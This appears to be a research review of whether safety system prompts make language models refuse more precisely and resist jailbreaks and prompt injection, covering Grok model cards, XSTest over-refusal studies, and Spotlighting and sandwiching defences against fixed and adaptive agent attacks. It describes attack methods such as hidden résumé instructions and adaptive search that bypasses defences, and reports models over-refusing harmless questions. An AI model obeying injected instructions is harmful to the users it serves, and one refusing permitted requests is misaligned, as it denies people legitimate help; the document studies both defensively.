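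| Model | Plain harmful requests | With user jailbreak | With system jailbreak | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 API | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
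| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 33 |

The Grok Code Fast 1 card gives 17.0 and 26.9 where the other cards give fractions such as 0.14. These must be percentages, since a rate written as a fraction can't exceed 1. The same card gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 and describes it as higher than Grok 4's, which was 0.43.

Grok Code Fast 1 shows most clearly that a safety prefix doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection. It had the prefix in training, testing and deployment, but more than a quarter of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. The policy's content may be part of the reason. A rule against helping with serious crime gives an agent little guidance on whether to obey an instruction in an email, especially one that only asks it to forward a file.

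xAI nevertheless reports "robustness to prompt injections" for this model, in a sentence that also appears in the Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards. The claims about reasoning over the policy and about the jailbreak warning recur in all three cards in nearly the same words. They are therefore weak evidence that the company measured the prompt's benefit separately for each model. The Grok 4 Fast card even contradicts itself on one point, reporting in one place that xAI instructs the model to be honest and in another that the deployed prompt contains no such instruction.

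Grok 4.20 did worst on both agent tests, and its model card is the only one without a safety prompt. This is consistent with the prompt having helped earlier models, but xAI also changed the model and its training, so the comparison can't isolate the prompt's effect.

xAI's automated audit included some scenarios in which the system prompt encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of them, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI calls the increase a side effect of improved instruction following. A model that follows a safety prompt more reliably may also follow a malicious one more reliably, which is a problem for any API that lets customers write the system prompt.

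### Does reasoning make refusals more precise?

Grok 4 Fast's results changed very little without reasoning, although turning it off should weaken the prompt if the prompt works because the model thinks through the policy. The rate rose by one point for system-message jailbreaks, by two for AgentHarm and by three for AgentDojo, and the other two rates stayed at zero. Grok 4.1 did worse with reasoning on all five measures. Both models had safety training, which may have taught them to refuse without deliberation, and reasoning can't do much to lower rates that are already near zero.

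The best support for xAI's explanation comes from its test of Grok 4 Fast on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that check whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states otherwise. Adding a short instruction to answer truthfully helped much more when the model could reason, cutting the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on and from 63% to 54% with reasoning off. This is the only comparison in these cards of a model with and without an instruction. But the added text also included directions for handling requests to present incorrect information, which is close to what MASK tests, so the result may not predict how well a refusal policy holds against someone trying to get around it.

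The claim that the safeguard is precise has to be tested separately, on harmless requests, and none of the 2025 model cards reports how often the models refused those. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the self-reminder more than doubled refusals of harmless requests.

Some outside evidence suggests that Grok 4 wasn't overcautious. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists a score of 0.97 for it on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, within the other five models' range of 0.95 to 0.99. But on HarmBench, where higher scores are safer, Grok 4 scored 0.40, the lowest of the six.

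The HarmBench score doesn't necessarily contradict xAI's answer rate of zero. HarmBench includes requests for misinformation and harassment, while xAI drew its test from the serious crimes its policy forbids. A narrow policy makes it easier for a model to refuse everything on a test drawn from that policy and still answer most other questions, but it also covers fewer harmful requests.

The 2026 cards include some harmless tasks. On HackerBench, an internal set of cybersecurity tasks, xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks and complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use ones. These figures reflect the combined effect of training, prompts and filters.

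### Why jailbreaks lowered the answer rate

Grok 4.1 answered harmful requests less often when a jailbreak was added, the opposite of what a jailbreak is meant to do. With reasoning, it answered 7% of plain harmful requests and 2% of those with a jailbreak. Without reasoning, the rates were 5% and zero.

The most likely reason is that the model recognised the jailbreaks. xAI used an internal set of single-turn templates, which are standard text wrapped around a request. The company had trained Grok Code Fast 1 to refuse common jailbreak strategies. If it did the same for Grok 4.1, a familiar template would be a clearer sign of bad intent than the request inside it. The test would then mainly show that Grok 4.1 refuses known templates and give little information about new ones, which is a general weakness of fixed attack sets.

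The rows may also measure different things. According to the card, the jailbreak test looks for requests that the model "previously would have refused" and now answers. If the 2% counts only those, it adds to the 7%, and the reasoning version would have answered about 9% of the requests when asked either plainly or with a jailbreak. Alternatively, some plain requests may have been ambiguous, and adding a jailbreak made the intent obvious. The card doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations, but under any of them 2% is a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

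As expected, the input filter missed more requests when they came with a prompt injection. Its miss rate rose from 3% to 20% for restricted biology and from zero to 12% for restricted chemistry.

xAI's later tests are broader, with multi-turn attacks and both published and internally discovered techniques, but the results still depend on the attack set. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, compliance with the company's standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a separate suite, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI treats failures as cases to monitor and patch, which would improve results on known attacks without necessarily helping against others.

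Outside testers found much larger weaknesses. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Grok 4.1 Fast, a related model, scored 4% on worst-case safety. Fixed templates often failed against the models in that study, but multi-turn attacks that approached the harmful goal in steps worked well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers broke Grok 4.5's safeguards for under $300, and those in its weakest area for $24. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks under the same conditions. These tests attacked all the safeguards together, so they can't show whether the prompt, the training or the filters failed.

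### SplxAI's test with and without a prompt

The missing comparison, Grok 4 with and without a system prompt, exists in a test by SplxAI, a security firm. The firm sells a tool that strengthens system prompts, and it used this test to promote the tool, so it had an interest in showing that prompts matter. In SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published five days after the model's release, the firm ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against three set-ups. One had no system prompt. Another had a basic prompt for a finance chatbot, similar to what an ordinary software company might write. The last had the same prompt after the firm's tool had rewritten it. The scores are out of 100, and higher is safer:

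| Set-up | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, no prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

If the results are roughly right, adding a short prompt took Grok 4 from resisting almost no attacks to resisting most of them. That would support xAI's claim that the prompt has a large effect. It would also mean that the model's safety training alone gave little protection in July 2025. xAI's card came out more than a month later, and the company may have changed the model or its safeguards in between.

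The size of the jump is less certain than it looks in the table, because some of the attacks make little sense without a system prompt. A model with no instructions has none to override and no business rules to break, which is why both models score zero on business alignment. The safety score is more informative, since a model can refuse to produce harmful content without being told to. GPT-4o did better than Grok 4 on safety.

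A prompt for a finance chatbot may also block harmful requests because they have nothing to do with finance. That would protect a bank's chatbot, but it wouldn't show that the model had become better at recognising harm. SplxAI reports no test of whether the prompted model still answered ordinary questions. It also didn't test GPT-4o with the basic prompt, so the results can't show whether Grok 4 gains more from a prompt than other models do.

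The evidence for the firm's own product is weaker than the evidence for prompts in general. On security, the basic prompt let about 9% of attacks through and the hardened one about 6%. The tool had rewritten the prompt based on failed tests, then retested it until the model resisted the original attacks. The hardened prompt's score therefore comes at least partly from attacks it was tuned on, and new attacks would probably succeed more often. The gain on business alignment was larger, at 12 points, but has the same problem. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* repeated the firm's scores without an independent test.

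Microsoft, which resells Grok models through its Azure cloud service, also added a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers can't disable. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* reports that the company added it after its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it offers directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* likewise warns of a higher risk of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft evidently thought a prompt was worth adding to a model that already had safety training, but its decision doesn't measure how many attacks the prompt stops.

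## Whether safety prompts improve judgement or only increase refusals

xAI credits Grok 4's system prompt with more precise refusals, but it didn't publish how often the prompted model refused harmless requests. Without that figure, a drop in harmful answers is ambiguous. The prompt may have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have made the model refuse more of everything that looks suspicious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects in an experiment on 13 models. Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the models refused, and had a much smaller effect on how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

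### Measuring discrimination separately from refusal

The method is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory. It starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, which is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

The theory treats the model as if it gave every request a score for apparent harm and refused those above a threshold. Unsafe requests score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Two formulas describe the result:

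d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe requests. If d' is zero, the model refuses both kinds equally often. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. Both formulas assume that the two sets of scores follow normal curves with equal spread. Gondil applied the same formulas in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) to models' predictions of their own refusals.

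Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, and a new system prompt raises these rates to 90% and 20%. Harmful answers halve, from 20% to 10% of unsafe requests, and a report that gave only this figure would make the prompt look very effective. But refusals of safe requests double, and d' stays at about 2.12, so the model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The drop in c from 0.22 to −0.22 shows that the prompt has only lowered the threshold for refusing. If the model had still refused only 10% of safe requests, d' would have risen to 2.56.

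Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how common unsafe requests are. If 10 requests in every 1,000 are unsafe, this prompt prevents one harmful answer and causes 99 more over-refusals. A developer might accept that for a service where a single harmful answer could be disastrous, but probably not for a shop's customer-service agent.

### The prompts and the requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority:

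- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking about unclear requests
- answering only with enough evidence
- following the instruction hierarchy
- treating outside text as data
- offering safe alternatives
- analysing harmful text without obeying it

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only named a priority, such as preventing harm. An explicit prompt added conditions, such as a requirement to refuse requests for dangerous operational guidance. A prompt at the third level also covered difficult cases, for example by telling the model to ask a question when the user's intent was unclear.

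For the refusal analysis, ten open models received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. HarmBench supplied 400 of the unsafe requests. The other 200 and all the safe ones came from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set designed to detect over-refusal. Its safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in Minecraft, are worded like unsafe ones, so a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse many of them. Most of its unsafe questions differ from a safe one by only a few words.

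The other three models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, the researchers gave each only 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged each response without seeing the request or the system prompt. It sorted responses into six kinds, including compliance, refusal, asking for clarification, and offering safe help in place of what the user wanted. To calculate d' and c, the researchers counted every kind except refusal as a failure to refuse.

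### Prompts changed the threshold more than discrimination

The researchers measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation that the factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Discriminability (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt on both measures. Discriminability (d') ranged from 0.98 for an older DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d' of 0.98 corresponds to refusing 69% of unsafe requests and 31% of safe ones, while a d' of 4.08 corresponds to refusing 98% and 2%.

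Prompts that prioritised refusing had the lowest average criterion (0.302), and prompts that prioritised answering had the highest (0.553). All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts than with the answering prompts. The practical difference is moderate. A model with a d' of 2.37, roughly the average in this experiment, would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the lower criterion, compared with 74% and 4% at the higher one.

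The prompt families differed less in discriminability (d'), and the direction of the differences varied between models. The answering prompts had the highest average d', at 2.46, compared with 2.28 for prompts about clarification and 2.25 for prompts about evidence. Telling models to be careful therefore appears to have made their judgement slightly worse, but the scoring could also explain the difference. The analysis counts a miss when a model responds to an unsafe request by asking what the user intends, even though the model hasn't caused any harm yet. Clarification prompts raised the share of responses that asked such questions from 32% to 47%.

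Clearer prompts led to more refusals. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those that also covered difficult cases. Discriminability was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, differences small enough to be chance. However, the clearer prompts also contained more instructions to refuse. The vague answering prompts only included an instruction to be helpful, while the longest versions mostly added an instruction to refuse harmful requests. This addition, rather than clarity, may explain some of the increase in refusals.

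Prompts also changed what models did instead of refusing. Instructions to offer safe alternatives raised the share of responses that did so from 2.8% to 6.8%. This could be an improvement for users, but d' doesn't measure it.

### How far the result can be trusted

The statistical analysis left out the condition without a system prompt, because it had no level of clarity. The effect sizes therefore measure how much the choice among these prompts matters, not the effect of adding a safety prompt to a model without one.

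The results for the three commercial models are imprecise. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so a single changed response moves the hit rate under one prompt by 12.5 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses that the providers' filters had blocked. But the main pattern holds without these models. For the ten open models alone, prompt family had a larger effect size on the criterion (0.360) than on discriminability (0.063).

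The judge's labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). That is low for six categories, but most disagreements were between categories that count the same in the refusal analysis, such as safe help and compliance. The judge and the rater disagreed about whether a response was a refusal in only 10 to 14 cases. Random errors of this kind lower the measured d' and could hide a small improvement in discrimination. The human check covered only the three commercial models, although the ten open models supplied most of the data.

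The absolute values of d' also depend on the mix of requests. All the safe requests came from XSTest, but two-thirds of the unsafe ones came from HarmBench, so a model could partly tell safe requests from unsafe ones by their style.

The unsafe requests in this experiment contained no jailbreaks, so it couldn't show whether a defensive prompt helps a model recognise a harmful request that a jailbreak has disguised. It therefore gives little reason to doubt that the self-reminder and goal prioritisation stopped the attacks they were tested on.

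### Adding a safety prompt to an unprompted model

In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues tested two older models: Llama 2 70B with and without its original system prompt, and Mistral 7B with and without a safety prompt from its developer. They labelled all the responses by hand. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on a newer model, Qwen3.5 27B. They compared a one-line prompt calling the model a helpful assistant with a long prompt on how to refuse supportively in areas such as self-harm and violence.

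The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates using the formulas. The Llama and Mistral rates count only full refusals, while the Qwen rates include partial ones.

| Model and prompt | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Llama 2, original prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Mistral, no prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
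| Mistral, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5, one-line prompt | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5, supportive refusal prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Qwen closely matches the invented example. Its discriminability barely changed, while its lower threshold for refusing reduced harmful answers and nearly doubled over-refusals, even though the longer prompt included an instruction to treat educational and research questions as ordinary ones.

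The original Llama 2 prompt did more harm than good on this test. The model already refused nearly every unsafe question without it, so the prompt could prevent very few unsafe answers, but it raised full refusals of safe questions from 14% to 38%. With the prompt, Llama 2 wouldn't engage with any question that mentioned Hitler. Meta withdrew the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised it.

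The results for Mistral, which its developer had deliberately released without moderation, were different. The safety prompt raised its refusals of unsafe questions by 64 points and of safe ones by about 9. Its threshold moved a long way, but d' also rose, so the prompt seems to have improved discrimination as well. The size of that gain is uncertain because the unprompted model fully refused only two of the 250 safe questions, and because unequal spreads in the two sets of scores can look like a change in d' when a threshold moves this far.

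The improvement was also uneven. With the safety prompt, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but complied with nearly identical requests about disabled people. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to models reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. They call system prompts "a crude and inconsistent method" of steering models, but expect that better prompts and more capable models might help.

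XSTest has become less informative as models have improved. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. Even a safety prompt that improved a model's judgement could therefore do little to reduce false refusals on XSTest.

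Some over-refusals come from a separate filter run by the provider rather than from the model. On a difficult set of harmless requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%, while the filter blocked 17.4%. Rewriting the system prompt may have no effect on how many requests the filter blocks.

### What changes inside the model

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined the same question using the activations of eight small open models. It considered whether safety prompts work by helping a model recognise harmful requests or by making it refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

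The researchers generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as constructing a false story and constructing a bridge. They kept the lengths similar so that neither length nor format would reveal which questions were harmful. For each question, they recorded the model's activations at the last token before the reply and reduced them to two dimensions.

The harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. None of the three safety prompts tested made the separation noticeably clearer. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly towards the region where the model refuses more often. This supports the second explanation and accounts for the extra refusals of harmless questions.

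A safety prompt can help a model refuse harmful questions while still answering nearly all harmless ones. Meta's safety prompt reduced OpenChat 3.5's harmful answers from 67% to 12%, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0% to 2%. OpenChat had little safety training, and its internal separation of harmful and harmless questions hadn't grown, so apparently it already held the relevant information and the prompt led it to act on it. Llama 2, which had extensive safety training, never answered the harmful questions, and the same prompt raised its refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%.

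Recognising harm and refusing harmful requests are therefore separate abilities, and d' measures only the second. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the same point about their own results. The evidence on recognition is also limited, because a two-dimensional plot can miss changes in other dimensions of the activations, and these questions were easier to tell apart than the borderline requests that cause most disputes.

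Zheng and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt itself by converting its tokens into adjustable numbers and training those numbers while leaving the model unchanged. The training pushed the model towards refusing harmful questions and away from refusing harmless ones. On 100 harmful requests from another test set, the eight models complied with 49.4% on average without a prompt, 10.3% with Meta's handwritten prompt and 1.4% with the trained version. The models refused 7.1% of new harmless questions with the handwritten prompt and 2.0% with the trained one.

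The model answered fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for refusal can't achieve both by itself, so input placed where the system prompt goes can improve the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. But the trained prompt is closer to a small amount of training than to an instruction, because it is a set of numbers that can't be typed into a chat interface, and producing it requires access to the model's parameters.

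### When a prompt could make refusals more precise

xAI's claim and these experiments could both be right if the benefit depends on the model reasoning about the policy before it answers, as xAI believes. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave their models little chance to do this. They turned off reasoning in the Qwen model that offered it, set it to low in the three commercial models, and limited the open models' responses to 512 tokens. That limit may have cut the DeepSeek models off while they were still reasoning, which could also help explain their low scores.

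Prompts that make a model consider harm before it answers have sometimes reduced both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested such a prompt on requests whose harm a model had to infer from a long text. GPT-4.1's safe responses rose from 20% to 76%, while its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. That fall is small, from about ten responses in 300 to five. The prompt also made GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b safer, but their over-refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3% and from 4.7% to 11.7% respectively, so it doesn't reliably reduce over-refusals. Goal prioritisation, which puts a safety note before the answer, also raised over-refusals, though by less than the self-reminder did.

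A detailed policy can also supply information that the model doesn't have. The 72 prompts in the main experiment expressed general priorities, and the test sets relied on general ideas of harm. A company's rules may differ, for example by allowing its security staff to discuss malware but forbidding advice on particular products. Safety training doesn't teach a model those rules, so a prompt that states them should raise d' substantially on a test scored against them. xAI measured Grok 4 in this way, against xAI's own policy.

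How much a prompt helps also depends on how the model behaves without one. Mistral and OpenChat gained a lot because they had been answering harmful requests that they could have refused. Grok 4 may have had similar room to improve, since SplxAI found that it resisted almost no attacks without a system prompt. A model that already refuses nearly everything harmful has little to gain and, like Llama 2, may just refuse more harmless requests. Training can change a model's default behaviour, and OpenAI has reported gains in both safety and helpfulness after training models on the instruction hierarchy.

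A developer could fairly easily test a claim that a safety prompt makes refusals more precise. The test would compare the model with and without the prompt on forbidden requests and on harmless ones close to the policy's boundary, and the developer would publish the refusal rates for both. If the prompt improves judgement, the model will refuse more forbidden requests without refusing more permitted ones. If both rates rise, d' shows whether the model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Repeating the test with reasoning turned off would show whether the benefit depends on the model reasoning through the policy.

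## Defensive prompts for agents under fixed and adaptive attacks

An agent that reads email or web pages can encounter attacks whose text is not harmful in itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that a request to transfer fifty dollars is ordinary from the user but an attack from a web page. A model that judges harm well may still obey such an attack. Defensive prompts for agents therefore try to make clear whose instructions the model should follow. Two well-known defenses are Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after that text. Both have stopped some fixed attacks, but attackers who revised their attempts got past them in most tests.

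### How the defences work

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed Spotlighting in two parts. Software first changes the outside text before the model reads it. The system prompt then explains the change and tells the model never to obey instructions in the changed text. There are three forms:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special symbol between all the words, so the mark runs through the whole text.
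- Encoding rewrites the text in another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

In the shop example, the agent would see a mark between every pair of adjacent words in a stranger's email, but none in the customer's question.

Nasr and colleagues later described Spotlighting as marking the trusted text and telling the model to pay extra attention to it, but all three forms in the original paper mark the untrusted text. The difference matters for security because an attacker gains by forging a mark of trust but not by adding marks of distrust.

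Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate the boundary. They assume that attackers will eventually see the whole system prompt, and recommend choosing a new random marker for each request. An attacker's chance of guessing a marker of length k, drawn from N possible characters, is 1/Nᵏ. For five characters from a set of ten, that is 1 in 100,000. A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model can still follow an instruction that is correctly marked as untrusted.

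In sandwiching, software repeats the user's request after the outside text, such as a stranger's email, without changing that text. The model therefore reads the user's task last before acting.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes robust prompt optimization (RPO), a jailbreak defence in which a program searches for a suffix that keeps the model from giving harmful answers. The suffix is a short piece of text added to the prompt, and the program optimises it against attacks. The suffix also works on models other than the one used to find it. RPO greatly reduced successful attacks on HarmBench and another jailbreak test set. Its designers acknowledge that it does not usually give full robustness, that it does not cover agents, and that publishing it might lead others to develop attacks that break it.

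### Results against fixed attacks

To test Spotlighting, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction for the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer entirely. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

A plain instruction not to obey the document made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, from about 60%. Datamarking worked much better, cutting the rate from about 50% to 3.1% when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents. When models answered questions about documents, datamarking cut the rate to 8.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. With datamarking, no attack succeeded on text-davinci-003 in either task. Since the instruction alone did so little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of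 the improvement on that model seems to have come from the mark itself.

Encoding lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates further, to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions, but the model often misread the encoded text and did much worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4 had little trouble with the encoded text. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

All 1,000 attacks used variations of the same crude strategy of making the model abandon its task. Attacks on agents are often harder to notice, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

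The researchers also tried adding worked examples of how to handle an injection, which brought GPT-3.5 Turbo below 5%. They were wary of this result because examples can reflect only attacks that developers already know, and it is hard to write examples that do not resemble the attacks in the test.

A larger test with fixed attacks came from the job site Indeed. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) studied software that asks a model to score how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Some real applicants had put instructions to the model in their résumés, in tiny white text that a recruiter would not see.

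Akdemir and Levy prepared ten injections of this kind and tested each on five OpenAI models with 24 prompting and defence techniques, for a total of 1,200 experiments. The techniques varied where the résumé appeared in the conversation, whether tags marked it as untrusted, and whether a warning about injections was in the system prompt or right beside the résumé. Some also asked the model to report suspected attacks.

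The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten injections without any special defence. The weaker gpt-4.1-mini also resisted all ten with an explicit warning and a defence designed for the task. On this test, switching to a better model gave as much protection as using a good prompt with a weaker one.

Akdemir and Levy call this 100% robustness, but they measured each injection's effect across many résumés together. They ran each injection on résumés from a set of 1,564 pairs of jobs and applicants, with about ten criteria per pair. An injection counted as successful if it significantly lowered the share of zero scores, which was about 34% without an attack. An injection that failed by this standard might still have helped some applicants. They also compared 24 techniques on the same ten injections, so the best technique may have done well partly because it suited those ten.

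The strongest warning told the model, as a fact, that the applicant was trying to manipulate it. The researchers could include this warning for every résumé with no apparent harm, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to produce any scores. This surprised them because they had expected to need a separate detector to decide when to include it.

A fixed list is a fairly realistic test for this product. The real applicants had mostly used phrases that circulate online, and an applicant normally can't see the score and try again. The test would become less realistic if someone practised on a copy of the system and published an injection that worked.

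### Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and sandwiching on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel settings. The fixed attack was a standard template included in the benchmark. The adaptive attack was a search program that had up to 800 attempts at each case and could revise them based on the agent's responses. Each cell in the table gives the fixed attack's success rate first, then the adaptive attack's.

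| Model | No defensive prompt | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive search. The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting, so most of the low figure comes from the model's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the rate from 30% to 28%, a difference of one or two cases. On models other than Meta SecAlign, the prompts did not much reduce the success rate of even the fixed attack.

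This result is far weaker than the one Hines and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because of the form of Spotlighting used. Nasr and colleagues describe "special delimiter tokens", which suggests that they tested delimiting, the form that Hines and colleagues recommend against.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95% figure. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defensive prompt. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defensive prompt, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The 28-point drop with Spotlighting is unlikely to be chance with 80 cases, but the researchers ran the search only once per case and report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They also conclude that defensive prompts don't make models more robust, which fits the other three models much better than GPT-5 Mini.

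Spotlighting also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 completed from 57% to 39%. For the other three models, neither prompt changed this share by more than about 6 points.

Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench with two kinds of automated attacker. One was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that came closer to success, and it had a 98% attack success rate. The other used the model's internal parameters and had a 96% success rate. They give no rates for the same attacks without RPO, so the results show that attackers can defeat the RPO suffix but not whether it hindered them.

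### Human attackers

The same researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants made 265 successful attacks on agents with Spotlighting and 178 on agents with sandwiching. For each defence, the organisers chose one user task and one attacker goal and ran this pair on several models, with and without the defence. They did not tell participants that a defence might be present.

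The share of submissions that succeeded rose with these defenses on some models and fell on others. With Spotlighting, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. With Sandwiching, it rose from 5.3% to 12.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and fell from 14.3% to 7.8% on Grok 4.

These shares are a poor measure of the prompts' effect, because participants differed in skill and in how often they submitted, and the prizes for the shortest successful attack encouraged people to keep submitting after they had already won. Still, participants got past both prompts on every model, including GPT-5 Mini, where fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, covering several kinds of defence, people as a group succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%.

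### Why the fixed results did not carry over

Part of the gap arises because the adaptive rate counts every case in which any of the attacker's attempts works, while the fixed rate counts only those in which one particular attack works.

The prompts in these tests seem to have blocked particular wordings and left the model's other weaknesses in place. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompts. Sandwiching relies on the assumption that an injection succeeds by distracting the model from the user's task. If the injected instruction appears to fit that task, emphasizing the task gives the model no reason to ignore the instruction.

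Spotlighting has a similar limit. It marks where a text came from, but users often want an agent to act on outside text, for example by adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. The model still has to decide which parts of the marked text to act on, and an attacker can keep revising an injected instruction until the model follows it.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Using separate frequencies kept conversations from triggering the controls by accident, but people who deliberately produced the right tones could make free calls. The networks later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, so the researchers describe Spotlighting as a way to reduce interference rather than a secure barrier. They also say they do not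 clearly understand why it helps.

More elaborate defences have the same problem. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences that retrain the model, clean the incoming text or try to detect attacks. Spotlighting and sandwiching were not among them. Defences that worked on some tasks often failed on others, and a program that revised its attacks in response to the defence got past many of them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also vulnerable.

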